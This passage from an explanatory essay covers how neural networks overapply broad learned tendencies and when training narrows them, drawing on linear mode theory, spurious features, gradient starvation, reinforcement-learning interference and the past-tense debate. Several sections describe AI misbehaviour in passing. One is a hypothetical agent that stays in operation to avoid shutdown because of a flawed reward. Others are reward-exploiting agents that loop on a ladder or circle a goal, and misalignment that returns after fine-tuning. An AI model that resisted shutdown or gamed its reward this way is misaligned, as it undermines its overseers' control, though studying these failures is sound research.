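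Rubruck and colleagues explain the difference with the theory of modes. A bias term strengthens the mode that treats all inputs alike, adding 1 to the square of its singular value, even if the bias starts at zero. They prove that when the data are suitably symmetric, this constant mode has the largest singular value, so the network learns it first. Similarities among the inputs can have the same effect. Convolutional networks without bias terms still learned the average answer first when they trained on ordinary digit images, which resemble one another, but not when the experimenters removed that resemblance by placing each digit in its own part of a larger image. For the human learners, Rubruck and colleagues could not tell whether the pictures or the people themselves were the cause.

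More recent theory suggests that networks do not always learn the average first. *Early learning in large residual networks* (2026) analyzes networks in which each layer adds a correction to the output of the layer before. One version first learns the constant part of the target. Another, whose output has no constant part, starts with the part that varies linearly with the input.

### The average answer comes back

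Kang and colleagues tested fully trained networks on inputs that differed more and more from the training data, such as noisy or rotated images, sketches in place of photographs, and product reviews by different users. They measured how unfamiliar each set of inputs was by training a separate classifier to distinguish it from the training data. As the inputs became less familiar, the networks' outputs moved toward the optimal constant solution. This happened in both image and text networks, across eight datasets and three measures of error.

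This seems to happen because the weights in each layer respond mainly to the few directions of activity that the training inputs use. An unfamiliar input produces less activity in those directions, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then reflects mostly the accumulated effect of the bias terms, which was close to the optimal constant solution in the networks that Kang and colleagues examined. An unfamiliar input to a real network therefore corresponds to the new context that shared only a constant with A and B.

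Kang and colleagues also report exceptions to this pattern. Images altered to fool a digit classifier produced stronger activity than normal images and moved the outputs away from the average. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs drifted toward its average answer as the photographs were blurred, but guessed higher and higher ages as noise was added. They suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If they are right, an unfamiliar input brings back the average answer only when it contains nothing that resembles a learned cue.

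The default also depends on what the network predicts. In one experiment, an agent earned +1 for correctly naming the object in an image, −4 for naming it incorrectly, and 0 for abstaining. With ten kinds of object, naming any given one earns −3.5 on average. A network trained to predict the reward of each option therefore drifted toward abstaining as the images got noisier. A standard classifier, trained only to pick the best option, almost never abstained, because naming the object was always the best option in the training data.

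The yard agent's default would also depend on how it was trained. If it learned to predict rewards, it would tend to collect timber in a very unfamiliar task, because collecting earns +1.5 points on average. If the penalty for being late were 20 points instead of 3, that average would drop to −0.2 and the agent would default to leaving the timber alone, even though the correct behavior in the hundred training tasks would be the same. An agent trained to copy the best action would lean toward collecting under either penalty, because collecting is the best action nine times out of ten. Kang and colleagues propose using this effect of rewards to make defaults more cautious, but they tested it only on single decisions and left tasks with many steps to later work.

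Noise and blur make the cues in an image hard to use and, as in the yard, going with the average when there are no usable cues is no evidence of a drive. Kang and colleagues did not set out to test whether a network falls back on its average answer when a cue it can use points to a different answer. The two studies together also don't establish that the constants a network learns first are the ones that dominate later, because a network could lose the average answer during training and arrive at it again by another route.

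*Exactness at Inference* (2026) points out that not all networks settle on a constant output for unfamiliar inputs. Some diverge, continuing whatever straight-line trend held at the edge of the training data. Those that settle on a constant tend to have high-dimensional inputs and components that bound their activity or outputs. The paper describes the constant as the more dangerous error in some respects, since a plausible middling answer attracts less suspicion than an absurd one. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) proves a related result for networks that predict from tables of data. Under an assumption about how their attention layers respond, these networks give the same prediction for all sufficiently unfamiliar queries, though it need not be the training average.

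### Features that outlast their usefulness

The broadest tendency a network can have is to give the same answer to every input. A habit may instead depend on a cue, such as collecting timber whenever the ground is dry because useful timber usually lies on dry ground. Researchers call a cue *spurious* if it accompanies the right answer in most training examples without determining it, and call the feature that does determine the answer *core*. If a network relies first on the spurious feature and later on the core one, researchers can check whether the spurious feature is still present in the network.

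Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, trained networks on strings of +1s and −1s. In one setup, the label depended on a core feature, which was whether ten particular positions held an even or an odd number of −1s. The same calculation on four other positions gave a simpler, spurious feature, which agreed with the label in a fraction λ of the examples. A small network with 100 hidden units learned the simpler feature first. It eventually learned the core feature too, even when λ was 0.99, but much more slowly. In their analysis, a spurious feature that the network has already learned multiplies the initial learning signal for the core feature by 4λ(1 − λ), which is 0.36 when λ is 0.9 and about 0.04 when λ is 0.99.

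To find out what remained of the spurious feature, Qiu and colleagues retrained only the network's last layer to predict it and measured the accuracy. When λ was high, the feature stayed easy to decode long after the network had mastered the core feature, and the weights connecting it to the output stayed large. This held even when training penalized large weights. When λ was about 0.6, the network partly forgot the spurious feature as it learned the core one.

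Mostly separate groups of hidden units learned the two features. The units that had learned the spurious feature continued to encode it, while other units gradually learned the core feature. Training thus added the core feature without removing the spurious one, much as in the linear theory, although these networks were nonlinear.

Their explanation of why the spurious feature survives starts from an idealized network whose output is the sum of two votes. The core feature votes for the right answer with strength γ_c, and the spurious feature votes with strength γ_s for whatever it indicates. The votes add up to γ_c + γ_s when the features agree and γ_c − γ_s when they disagree, so the network is right in both cases as long as γ_c is larger. With φ standing for the function that turns a vote into a probability, the average error is

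−λ·ln φ(γ_c + γ_s) − (1 − λ)·ln φ(γ_c − γ_s).

Before the network has learned anything about the core feature, the best value of γ_s is ln(λ/(1 − λ)), or about 2.2 when λ is 0.9. Qiu and colleagues write that it would fall to zero if γ_c could grow without limit. But minimizing the formula for ever larger fixed values of γ_c shows that it falls only to half its starting value, which is about 1.1 when λ is 0.9 and 0.2 when λ is 0.6. Their case for persistence is therefore slightly stronger than they claim. The spurious feature keeps some influence because it still increases the network's confidence in the right answer on most examples, nine in ten when λ is 0.9.

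When Qiu and colleagues retrained the last layer on data in which the two features disagreed as often as they agreed, the network relied less on the units that carried the spurious feature, and its accuracy improved on examples where the features disagreed. The hidden layer still contained the spurious feature, but that feature had much less influence on the output. Finding a trace of an early tendency inside a network is therefore weak evidence about its behavior unless the trace is still connected to the output.

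In later work, networks also rely on simple cues early in training, but the results on what survives are more complicated. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) describes a network that quickly learned the color of digits and only later came to depend mainly on their shape. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) followed individual units in a network trained on colored digits, where color was the spurious feature. With a high learning rate, nearly all the units that responded mainly to the digit early on still did so at the end, while units that responded mainly to color often stopped doing so. Large updates, which presumably came from digits in misleading colors, kept resetting the color units. Whether an early tendency leaves a lasting group of units may therefore depend on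 the learning rate.

It is also doubtful that units divide cleanly into two groups. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that no single layer of a vision network was responsible for learning spurious features or losing core ones, which suggests that retraining the last layer will work better on some networks than on others. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyzes a model in which the spurious and core features compete as they develop. The spurious feature eventually suppresses the core one, and does so completely when the spurious correlation is at its maximum.

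### Extinction and renewal in animals

Psychologists have asked the same question about animals. A rat that repeatedly hears a tone just before a mild shock comes to fear the tone. If the tone then sounds many times without a shock, the fear fades, a process called *extinction*. In experiments that Mark Bouton and Robert Bolles published in 1979, rats learned the fear in one box and lost it in another. When the tone sounded in the first box again, the fear came back, an effect known as *renewal*. Bouton and others later found renewal in a third box, where neither phase had taken place, though it was usually weaker there. Bouton concluded that extinction leaves much of the original learning intact and adds new learning that depends more on context than the original does.

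A network with a single layer of weights, all starting at zero, reproduces the pattern. It has one input for the tone and one for each box. Training it to predict a shock of strength 1 when the tone plays in the first box gives the tone and that box a weight of 1/2 each. In the second box, the network then predicts 1/2 from the tone alone. Extinction there lowers the prediction to 0 by reducing the tone's weight to 1/4 and giving the second box a weight of −1/4. When the tone plays again in the first box, the network predicts 3/4, and in a third box it predicts 1/4.

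But the rats probably don't work this way. The calculation requires the second box to come to suppress fear on its own, and when Bouton and his colleagues tested for this effect, they found little sign of it. Bouton proposed instead that the box determines which of two memories the tone brings to mind, which makes it more like a switch than a term in a sum. A nonlinear network could also learn a switch, and its behavior in a new context would then depend on which setting that context produced.

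The experiments also differ from ordinary training in their timing. The rats learned one rule before meeting conditions where it no longer held, whereas the network in the two-context example trained on A and B together from the start. In Bouton's account, the first thing learned has an advantage in new contexts. It has none in the linear theory when the contexts are mixed, and in the halfway context "gather more" and "stop when done" are both at 0.5. The yard agent's default favors timber because timber helped in ninety tasks out of a hundred. A rat's fear also tends to recover with time alone after extinction, while a network's weights don't change until someone trains it again.

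Returning to the first box is a poor analogy for an unwanted drive anyway, because the tone really did predict a shock there. Only the third box tests what the animal does by default. In machine learning, the closest counterpart to extinction is training a finished model further to remove a behavior it has already learned. The phases do come one after the other in that case, and researchers have described a *conditional misalignment* in which bad behavior disappears on ordinary prompts but returns on others.

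## When a network never learns the exceptions

In the two-context example, the network always learns to stop gathering in B. Its trainers score every behavior in both contexts, training runs for long enough, and the inputs for A and B are easy to tell apart. Without these advantages, a network can go on overapplying a broad tendency for as long as it trains. Narrowing has five conditions:

1. Overapplying the tendency counts against the network in training.
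2. The exceptions are strong enough for the network to learn in the time available.
3. Some error remains until the network has learned the distinction that matters.
4. The network can tell the exceptions from the other contexts.
5. In reinforcement learning, the agent sometimes tries holding back.

### Contexts in which nobody scores the tendency

Suppose the trainers score the four common behaviors in both contexts but score "gather more" only in A. (They leave out "stop when done" altogether.) The table of targets then has a gap:

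| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four common behaviors | 1 | 1 |
| "Gather more" | 1 | no score |

The network can reach zero training error with any value in the gap, so the value it learns there depends on how it learns. The *rank* of a table is the number of modes needed to build it. If the missing value is 1, all the rows are alike and one mode is enough, while any other value requires two. A deep linear network with small initial weights learns the strongest mode first. That mode alone can fit every scored cell, which leaves no error to make a second one grow. "Gather more" therefore ends up close to 1 in B, whereas it never rose above 0.465 when the trainers scored everything.

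A shallow network whose weights start at zero would leave the missing value at 0, because the weight that links B's input to "gather more" affects only the unscored cell, so training never updates it. In this case, depth therefore changes what the network ends up learning as well as how it learns.

Filling such gaps is called *matrix completion*, and researchers often use it to study what networks do when the data allow more than one solution. Bai, Zhao and Zhang (2024), in *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion*, trained two-layer linear networks on a table of four rows and four columns with one missing cell. The table had a rank of 3 if the missing value was 1.2 and a rank of 4 otherwise. With small initial weights, the networks reached the rank-3 solution. Their rank rose one step at a time, nearly reaching the best fit available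 at each rank before moving to the next. With large initial weights, they almost always ended at rank 4.

This preference for low rank appeared only when the scored cells were *connected*, meaning that any scored cell could be reached from any other by stepping between scored cells in the same row or column. The common behaviors connect A and B. If the trainers scored only "gather more" in A and "stop when done" in B, nothing would connect the two contexts. In one disconnected table that Bai and colleagues tested, the missing values depended partly on the random initial weights. A tendency thus spreads into an unscored context through the behaviors that the two contexts share. Bai and colleagues' proof that training finds the lowest rank assumes that training reaches the best solution at each rank along the way, and they leave open why connected data have this effect.

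Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) found in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* that adding layers strengthens the tendency toward low-rank solutions. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026) reports the same trend in a simplified model of classification, where networks often reached low-rank solutions even though a higher-rank solution separated the classes by a wider margin.

The value in the gap can also exceed every value the trainers scored. If B called for the four common behaviors at a strength of 2 instead of 1, the rank-1 solution would also put "gather more" in B at 2. The agent would then gather more eagerly in B, where nobody had scored gathering, than where gathering had earned a reward. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) proves that in some completion problems, with a probability of at least one half, training drives the overall magnitude of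 the values in the completed table toward infinity while the table's rank approaches the minimum.

If an error on "gather more" in B counts for a hundredth as much as any other error, the network still corrects the value, but slowly. The value rises almost to 1 before it starts to fall, and the mode that corrects it takes more than 100τ to be half learned, compared with about 5τ if the error counts in full.

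Trainers might also notice the gap and start scoring it later. Shin and Yun (2026), in *Implicit Bias and Loss of Plasticity in Matrix Completion*, studied networks that trained on a few cells of a table and then resumed training with more. Deeper networks still reached low-rank solutions, but two-layer networks did not if they had first learned different parts of the table independently, even when the added cells would have connected those parts if included from the start. What a network learns from incomplete scoring can therefore affect how it fills the remaining gaps after the scoring improves.

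Collecting spare keys had likewise never reduced the maze agent's reward in training. The simplest remedy is to add training cases in which the habit does reduce reward. Researchers have tried this with agents in the video game CoinRun.

### Exceptions too weak for the time available

In the linear theory, a network eventually learns every exception that its trainers score, but weak modes grow so slowly that training may end first. A mode of strength 0.1 that starts at 0.001 takes about 23τ to be half learned, while the shared mode in the two-context example, with a strength of 3, takes 1.33τ. After 10τ, the weak mode has reached 7% of its final value. Alongside a shared mode of strength 3, it accounts for about 0.1% of the total squared error at the start of training, so failing to learn it has little effect on the total.

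A mode of strength 0.1 can change any single prediction by at most 0.1, so failing to learn it matters only where two behaviors have similar values. In larger tables, however, a mode that is weak compared with the others can still determine what the agent does in a particular context. If only one of the yard's hundred tasks is an exception, the two modes have strengths of about 22.3 and 0.89. The weaker mode takes about 17 times as long as the stronger to reach half its final value, compared with about six times as long when there are ten exceptions. Until then, the network predicts about 0.8 for collecting timber in the one task where doing so is wrong.

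Rarity slows learning in much the same way. If a context has its own mode but occurs a tenth as often, it contributes a tenth as much to the average update, and the network takes ten times as long to learn it.

Bai and colleagues find a similar delay in tables with gaps. A network that starts at a small distance α from a saddle point stays near it for a time of about

(1/λ)·ln(1/α),

where λ is the rate at which the fastest-growing departure from the saddle grows. That rate depends on the largest pattern in the remaining error. As the network learns the stronger patterns and the remaining ones get weaker, it has to wait longer for each next step.

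### When the error runs out

In the linear theory, which assumes squared error, learning the broad pattern does not delay the exceptions. Most classifiers and language models minimize *cross-entropy* instead. If a network gives the right answer a probability of p, the error on that example is −ln p, and the example's push on the network's output is proportional to 1 − p. The push is therefore 50 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5. Once the network gets an example right with confidence, training on that example changes the network very little, even if it relied on the wrong cue.

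*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation* for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) gave the term a general definition. One feature starves another if strengthening the first in the data reduces the network's response to the second at the end of training. They prove that this happens in a simplified network with two classes and two features of unequal strength, as long as learning one feature affects the other.

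They also showed it in a nonlinear network with 500 hidden units, which had to separate two classes of points on a plane. When the horizontal position alone could not quite separate them, the network used both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points slightly so that the horizontal position was enough, and the network ignored the vertical one. Neither longer training nor several common changes to the training method made the network use the vertical coordinate again.

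A thought experiment illustrates the problem. A network studies a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in each position. It can learn chess or learn to follow the arrows. Once it follows the arrows, it makes no errors on the book, so nothing pushes it to learn chess.

It is less obvious how starvation could preserve a broad tendency, because a yard agent that keeps collecting timber in an exception keeps making errors that training can correct. Starvation becomes a problem when the agent corrects those errors by using a poor cue. Suppose every message-carrying task in training has both a ringing bell and a gray sky, and the agent finds the sky easier to detect. It learns to leave the timber alone under gray skies, its errors disappear, and it never learns about the bell. If it later hears the bell under a blue sky, it stops for timber, because it narrowed its behavior using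 the sky instead of the cue its trainers wanted.

Something like this happened when Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network to distinguish the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Color matched the label in 80% of one set of training images and 90% of another. The digit's shape matched it only 75% of the time, because a quarter of the labels were wrong. In the test images, color matched the label only 10% of the time. The network scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% in the test, whereas a network trained on gray images scored 73.0% in the test. Following color alone would have scored only about 85% in training, so the network trained on colored images must have got some of the exceptions right in another way, perhaps by memorizing individual images.

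Pezeshki and colleagues then replaced the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs. This keeps the network from becoming so confident that it stops learning from its examples, and test accuracy rose to 68.4%. On blank colored images, the new network still followed color as consistently as the first, but with less confidence, so when an image did contain a digit, the digit's shape could outweigh the color.

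In a test with photographs of celebrities, blond men made up 0.85% of the training images. An ordinary network judged hair color correctly in 94.6% of the test images overall, but in only 40.4% of those of blond men, its worst group. A version of the same penalty raised accuracy on blond men to 83.2% and lowered overall accuracy by three points. These results show that a different training objective can recover a starved feature. However, the researchers tuned their penalty on the colored digits with access to the test images, which trainers would not normally have.

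Exceptions that a network still gets wrong can be enough to overcome gradient starvation. In experiments by Qiu and colleagues, networks eventually learned the true feature even though a misleading one was right in 99% of the examples.

### When the exceptions cost more than they save

The number of training examples also matters. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a problem of compression. Imagine sending someone the correct answers to N examples in as few bits as possible. It is necessary to send a rule for predicting the answers, which costs L bits, and then whatever the rule fails to predict, which costs an average of c bits per example. The total is

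L + N·c.

A simple rule has a low L and a high c. A more complex rule is worth its extra cost only when N is large enough for the savings to cover it:

N > (L_complex − L_simple) / (c_simple − c_complex).

In the yard, the simple rule is "collecting timber is right 90% of the time". It leaves about 0.47 bits per task unexplained, while a longer rule that includes the exceptions leaves none. If describing the exceptions takes 200 more bits, the longer rule saves more bits than it adds after about 430 tasks. If only one task in a hundred is an exception, the simple rule leaves 0.08 bits per task unexplained, and the longer rule needs about 2,500 tasks to make up the same 200 bits.

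Marty and colleagues compared this idealized learner with real networks trained to tell low digits from high ones. The images contained three features: the shape of the digit, a color that often matched the label, and a small watermark from a set of arbitrary patterns. They measured a feature's complexity by adding up the extra errors a network made before it learned to use the feature, so simple features were those that networks learned quickly. They then trained new networks on datasets of different sizes and recorded the size at which the networks switched from relying mainly on one feature to another. The predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976.

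Adding data did not always help. Networks with little data relied on color, those with more relied on shape, and those with even more relied on the watermarks, which predicted the label best in training but would be useless with a new set of patterns. A yard agent with enough training tasks might likewise begin by collecting timber everywhere, then learn to respond to the bell, and finally recognize each message-carrying task by the scratches on its fence. Its training scores would improve at every step, but after the last step it would go back to collecting timber in a new task with a bell and an unfamiliar fence.

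The account fits the digits better than it fits a broad tendency with exceptions, because it compares rules that use entirely separate features, whereas an agent that learns exceptions keeps the broad rule and adds to it. The real networks also moved gradually from one feature to the next, while the idealized learner switches at once. Marty and colleagues suggest that earlier training on varied data makes complex rules easier to learn. A network that already represents bells might then need far fewer examples to learn that timber is useless when a bell rings.

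### Contexts that look the same

If the inputs for A and B are identical, the network has to give the same answer in both, and under squared error that answer converges to the average of the correct ones. If A is twice as common as B, "gather more" ends up at 2/3 in both, however long training lasts. Marty and colleagues describe the general case, in which a network that cannot identify which environment an input came from has to average over all the environments in proportion to their frequency.

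A partly reliable cue may change what an agent believes without changing what it does. Suppose the yard agent hears a bell in 80% of the exceptions and mistakenly hears one in 20% of the other tasks. Exceptions make up a tenth of all tasks, so a bell raises the chance that the task is an exception from 10% to about 31%. Collecting timber still earns 0.69 × 2 − 0.31 × 3, or about 0.46 points on average. The agent should therefore keep collecting, because holding back is better only when the chance of an exception exceeds 40%. If it heard false bells in only 10% of the other tasks, the chance after a bell would be 47%, and holding back would be better.

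A clearer cue would correct this collecting only if the agent then had a chance to learn what the cue meant. An agent trained only with muffled bells may have learned to ignore them, and may keep ignoring them when they are loud.

The cue must also reach the agent before it acts. If the bell starts ringing only after the agent has picked up the timber, the agent cannot use it to decide whether to stop. If the agent has to look around to find the cue, an agent that always goes straight to the timber cannot learn from it until it tries something else.

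### Agents that never hold back

In supervised learning, trainers tell the network the right answer regardless of its own answer. A reinforcement learning agent, however, learns the value of holding back only if it sometimes holds back. In *policy gradient* methods, a common type of reinforcement learning, the agent chooses actions at random with certain probabilities, and training raises the probability of actions that led to reward. An action that the agent never takes can't earn a reward, so its probability doesn't rise.

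Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, worked out the consequences in a small example with two contexts and two actions. One action earns a reward of 1 in the first context and nothing in the second, and the other action does the reverse. The agent has a separate weight for each context and one weight that affects both. If the actions are gathering, which pays in A, and holding back, which pays in B, the shared weight is a general inclination to gather. Let J_A be the probability that the agent gathers in A, and J_B the probability that it holds back in B. Then

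dJ_B/dt = 2J_B²(1 − J_B)² − J_A(1 − J_A)·J_B(1 − J_B).

The first term comes from what the agent learns in B. The second is interference from A, where each success at gathering strengthens the agent's general tendency to gather. If the agent gathers in A half the time and holds back in B a tenth of the time, the interference is larger, so holding back in B becomes rarer even though it is always rewarded.

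After the agent has fully learned to gather in A, the interference ends and only the first term remains. But J_B may be tiny by then, and its growth depends on its own square. When supervised learning replaces reinforcement, the corresponding term is 2J_B(1 − J_B)², in which J_B is not squared. These two expressions give the time until the agent holds back in B half the time, in the units of the equation above:

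| Chance of holding back in B when the interference ends | Policy gradient | Supervised learning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 54 | 2.8 |
| 0.1% | 506 | 4.0 |

Each tenfold drop in the chance of holding back makes policy gradient learning take eight to ten times as long, but adds little to supervised learning time. If the chance is exactly zero, the agent never learns.

A heavy penalty for gathering in B has little effect on an agent that almost never does anything else, even though the agent receives it constantly. The average policy gradient depends on the difference in reward between the two actions, multiplied by J_B(1 − J_B), which is close to zero when the agent almost always gathers in B. Raising the reward difference from 1 to 3 shortens the longest wait in the table from 506 to 169, while letting the agent hold back ten times as often shortens it to 54.

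Learning stalls for longer when there are more than two contexts. In simulations with eight, Schaul and colleagues found that the agent usually learned a few contexts together and then the rest one at a time, with each plateau exponentially longer than the one before. They suggest that interference suppresses the last contexts throughout the earlier stages. Rare exceptions to a useful habit would probably be among the last contexts learned.

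Removing either cause eliminates the problem. Training a separate network for each context removes the interference. Learning from actions chosen uniformly at random removes the dependence on the agent's own habits. Making even 10% of actions random keeps the rate of learning above zero when the agent has no inclination of its own to hold back.

Random actions help less when the agent must hold back many times in a row. Suppose the yard agent delivers its message on time only if it passes ten piles of timber without stopping. If it passes each pile with probability one half, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. The bandit example involves only one decision. Schaul and colleagues also caution that many deep reinforcement learning systems show no plateaus even in complex environments, possibly because standard techniques already reduce the problem. Their equations therefore explain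 how an agent can get stuck, but not how often this happens.

### What it costs to treat a means as an end

Training has more to correct when a tendency loses a lot of reward where it is misapplied. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* gives an example in which the lost reward can be calculated for an agent that values a means for its own sake. The agent moves between three states. It earns nothing in the common state, loses 1 point for each step it spends in the means state, and earns M points when it reaches the goal. At each step in the common state, it has a small chance ε of moving to the means state. There it can stay or go on to the goal, after which it returns to the common state.

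Suppose M is 20 and ε is 1/100. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 19 points, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the agent mistakenly values each step in the means state at +1 instead of −1. It then expects 1 point per step if it stays there and only about 0.21 if it keeps cycling, so it stays forever and loses a point at every step, the worst possible result. Any mistaken value above about 0.2, only a hundredth of the goal's value, would have the same effect.

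The paper proves a more general version for reward functions that mix the true reward of each state with the future reward that an ideal agent could expect from there. For any fixed share of the second part, however small, the agent gets stuck if M is large enough and ε is small enough. This mistake greatly reduces the reward the agent earns, because it can reach the rewarding state only rarely but can occupy the means state as often as it likes, while earning much less there than it could elsewhere.

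Trainers who scored such an agent by its true reward would see a loss of about 1.2 points per step. This would give them a strong reason to correct the agent and give training a large error to work with, though the agent would still have to try moving on now and then. But the trainers' reward may itself be wrong. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, researchers trained an agent on a reward function learned from human feedback. The function rewarded climbing a ladder on the way to a key, and the agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Further training on the same reward would only have strengthened the habit.

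The paper adds a hypothetical example in which the agent is meant to shut down. If the reward function also rewards steps toward shutdown, the agent may earn more reward by staying in operation and repeating those steps. It would then show a convergent tendency because of a flaw in the reward, even though staying in operation does not serve the intended goal.

Designers can avoid such trouble by rewarding the agent for moving closer to a goal and subtracting the same reward when it moves away, so that it gains nothing by going back and forth. The paper cites a 1999 method for adding rewards without changing which behavior is best. It also describes an earlier agent that learned to ride a simulated bicycle. The agent was rewarded for getting closer to its destination, and it circled the destination instead of stopping there.

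A mistaken value can also be harmless during training. Suppose the agent in the three-state example always leaves the common state after one step, so that a full cycle takes three. If it values the means state at +1, it expects 7 points per step from going around and 1 from staying, so it keeps going around. It would get stuck only if it valued the means state at more than 10. With any value between −1 and 10, it behaves exactly like an agent with the correct values and earns the same reward, so its trainers have no error to correct. If it then moves to an environment where each return to the goal takes a hundred steps, a value of 1 is enough to keep it in the means state permanently. Whether training would penalize real convergent tendencies therefore depends partly on how long an agent has to wait to reach its goal in the training tasks.

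## Networks and learners that overgeneralize and then differentiate

A network that meets the five conditions should overapply a broad pattern for a time and then learn its exceptions. Psychologists who used networks to model how children learn saw this happen long before anyone could explain it mathematically. More recent examples come from transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. The examples differ in what remains of the broad pattern at the end.

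### The pine tree's leaves

In *Semantic Cognition*, Rogers and McClelland (2003) trained a nonlinear network on facts about plants and animals. The network received an item and a relation, such as "canary" and "can", and had to activate every property that completed the statement, such as "fly" and "sing". The pine was the only plant in the set without leaves, and the canary was the only animal that could sing.

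By epoch 1,500, training had corrected the network 150 times on whether the pine has leaves, but the network still strongly predicted that it does. The network also showed no sign of having learned that canaries sing. It correctly predicted properties that the pine and the canary share with their close relatives, such as that canaries fly and that pines have no legs. Both errors faded as training continued. At first, the network represented the pine much like any other plant, so training on the other plants soon reversed the corrections for the pine.

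Rogers and McClelland compare the network's errors with those of children in an experiment that Rochel Gelman published in 1990. Children looked at pictures and explained why things could or couldn't move up and down a hill by themselves. They said that an echidna, a spiny mammal, had feet, although the picture didn't show any, and they overlooked the feet on a statue. To imitate the echidna error, Rogers and McClelland stopped training at epoch 3,000 and gave the network a new item known only to have fur. They left the weights alone and adjusted the item's internal activity until the network output "has fur". The network then also predicted that the item had legs and could move.

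Gelman suggested that children may be predisposed to link an animal's movement to the body parts that make it possible. The simulation shows that ordinary generalization could also produce the children's answer, but it doesn't rule out her explanation. The children's answer is also only partly like the network's error about the pine. Echidnas do have feet, so the children guessed correctly about something they couldn't see, whereas the network attributed leaves to the pine despite 150 corrections.

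In another simulation, Rogers and McClelland gave each of 16 items six properties that tended to occur together and six that each grouped the items in a different way. All the properties were equally common, but the network learned the ones that occurred together much sooner, so frequency alone did not determine how early it learned a property. It learned properties that came in matched pairs at an intermediate speed. The linear theory gives a similar result, since "gather more" spreads to context B only through the behaviors that A and B share. A network would therefore learn a habit of gathering especially early if the tasks that reward it also share many other behaviors.

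There is some evidence that people learn in the same order. In *A Parallel Distributed Processing approach to semantic cognition*, Rogers and McClelland describe how infants first treat members of broad categories as alike and only later make subtler distinctions. In *Learning Dynamics of Semantic Knowledge in Humans and Neural Networks*, Rubruck, Saxe and Summerfield (2023) taught 49 adults the properties of pictured planets. Participants were most accurate on the most widely shared properties, and their choices were more like those of networks with small initial weights than those of networks with large ones. However, the differences in accuracy between broad and specific properties did not change significantly over the session, so the experiment shows that shared properties are easier to learn but provides less clear evidence on whether adults learn in stages.

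### A pattern that other parts of the network cancel

The pine experiment does not show whether the tendency to predict leaves disappeared from inside the network or only from its answers. In *A Mathematical Theory of Context Controlled Semantic Development*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) looked inside a similar network. They trained a ReLU network on eight items, each shown in three contexts. Some of an item's properties were correct in every context and others in only one. After 1,500 epochs, the network still predicted properties for a whole category when only some members had them, for example that all birds can fly, but its error was zero by the end of training.

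To find out how the first network did this, Jarvis and colleagues built a second network from linear pathways that they could switch on or off for each context. With four pathways, the second network matched the first network's error throughout training. One pathway was on in all three contexts, and each of the others was on in two.

Each pathway that is on in only two contexts still produces outputs for properties that belong to all three. Some of these outputs are wrong, but the other pathways learn to cancel them, so the trained network's final answers are perfect. Jarvis and colleagues say that the errors would return if this cancellation were disrupted. The linear theory predicts a similar cancellation in the example with contexts A and B, but here it occurs in a nonlinear network that learned for itself which units to switch off in each context.

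Because of this switching, when Jarvis and colleagues taught the network a new property of one item in one context, it extended the property to similar items in that context but not to the other contexts. In the earlier linear network, half the strength of a behavior taught in A still carried over to B at the end of training. Nonlinear networks may therefore keep what they learn later more separate between contexts, although Jarvis and colleagues' network received an explicit label for each context and had only 24 combinations of item and context to learn.

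### Learning the English past tense

Most English verbs form the past tense by adding "-ed", but irregular verbs such as "come" and "fly" don't. Psychologists often describe children as learning the irregular forms in three stages. A child first says "came", then sometimes says "comed", and finally returns to "came", so a graph of the child's accuracy over time is shaped like a U.

Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), in *On learning the past tenses of English verbs*, trained a network to turn the sounds of a verb's stem into those of its past tense. The network had a single layer of adjustable weights and no explicit rule about "-ed", yet its accuracy on irregular verbs followed a U-shaped curve. They presented the network as a model of how children learn.

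Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 that the curve came from a change in the training vocabulary. Rumelhart and McClelland had started the network on a small set of mostly irregular verbs and then added many regular ones, claiming that young children know disproportionately many irregular verbs. Pinker and Prince cited evidence that the ratio of regular to irregular verbs in the speech children hear stays constant, and that children's own early vocabulary isn't disproportionately irregular. By their estimate, the network preferred the correct form for only about 67% of verbs. It also made errors that children rarely make, such as "ated". But in a letter posted online, *Pinker & Prince Reply (long version)* (1988), they denied ever claiming that such networks could not, in principle, learn the rule.

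Their objection also applies to agents. If the yard agent trained mainly on carrying messages and then switched to building bridges, it might start collecting timber while carrying messages, even though it had long ignored timber during that task. This change would reflect the order of its tasks and would not show that it learns coarse patterns before fine ones.

Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman argued that U-shaped learning does not require a change in vocabulary. They trained networks with an intermediate layer on artificial languages of short, made-up words. Regular and irregular patterns competed for the same weights, and the networks got individual verbs right, then wrong, then right again, even when the vocabulary stayed the same. Plunkett and Marchman called this a *micro* U-shape because the errors appeared at different times for different verbs, instead of all the irregular verbs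 getting worse together.

Records of children's speech suggest that children don't go through a stage in which the broad pattern takes over. An analysis of 11,500 irregular past-tense forms in the speech of 69 children found a median error rate of 2.5%. The rate stayed roughly constant from the late twos into the school years, and the errors affected most irregular verbs. The errors followed a long period of correct use, as the U-shaped account predicts, but the analysis found no support for Rumelhart and McClelland's idea that an influx of regular verbs causes them.

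### Networks that learn nearly every irregular verb

Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, returned to the debate with a much more capable kind of network. One part reads the sounds of the stem one at a time, and another produces the sounds of the past tense. Their list had 4,039 verbs, 168 of them irregular. They trained the network on four-fifths of the list and kept this training set and each verb's frequency fixed.

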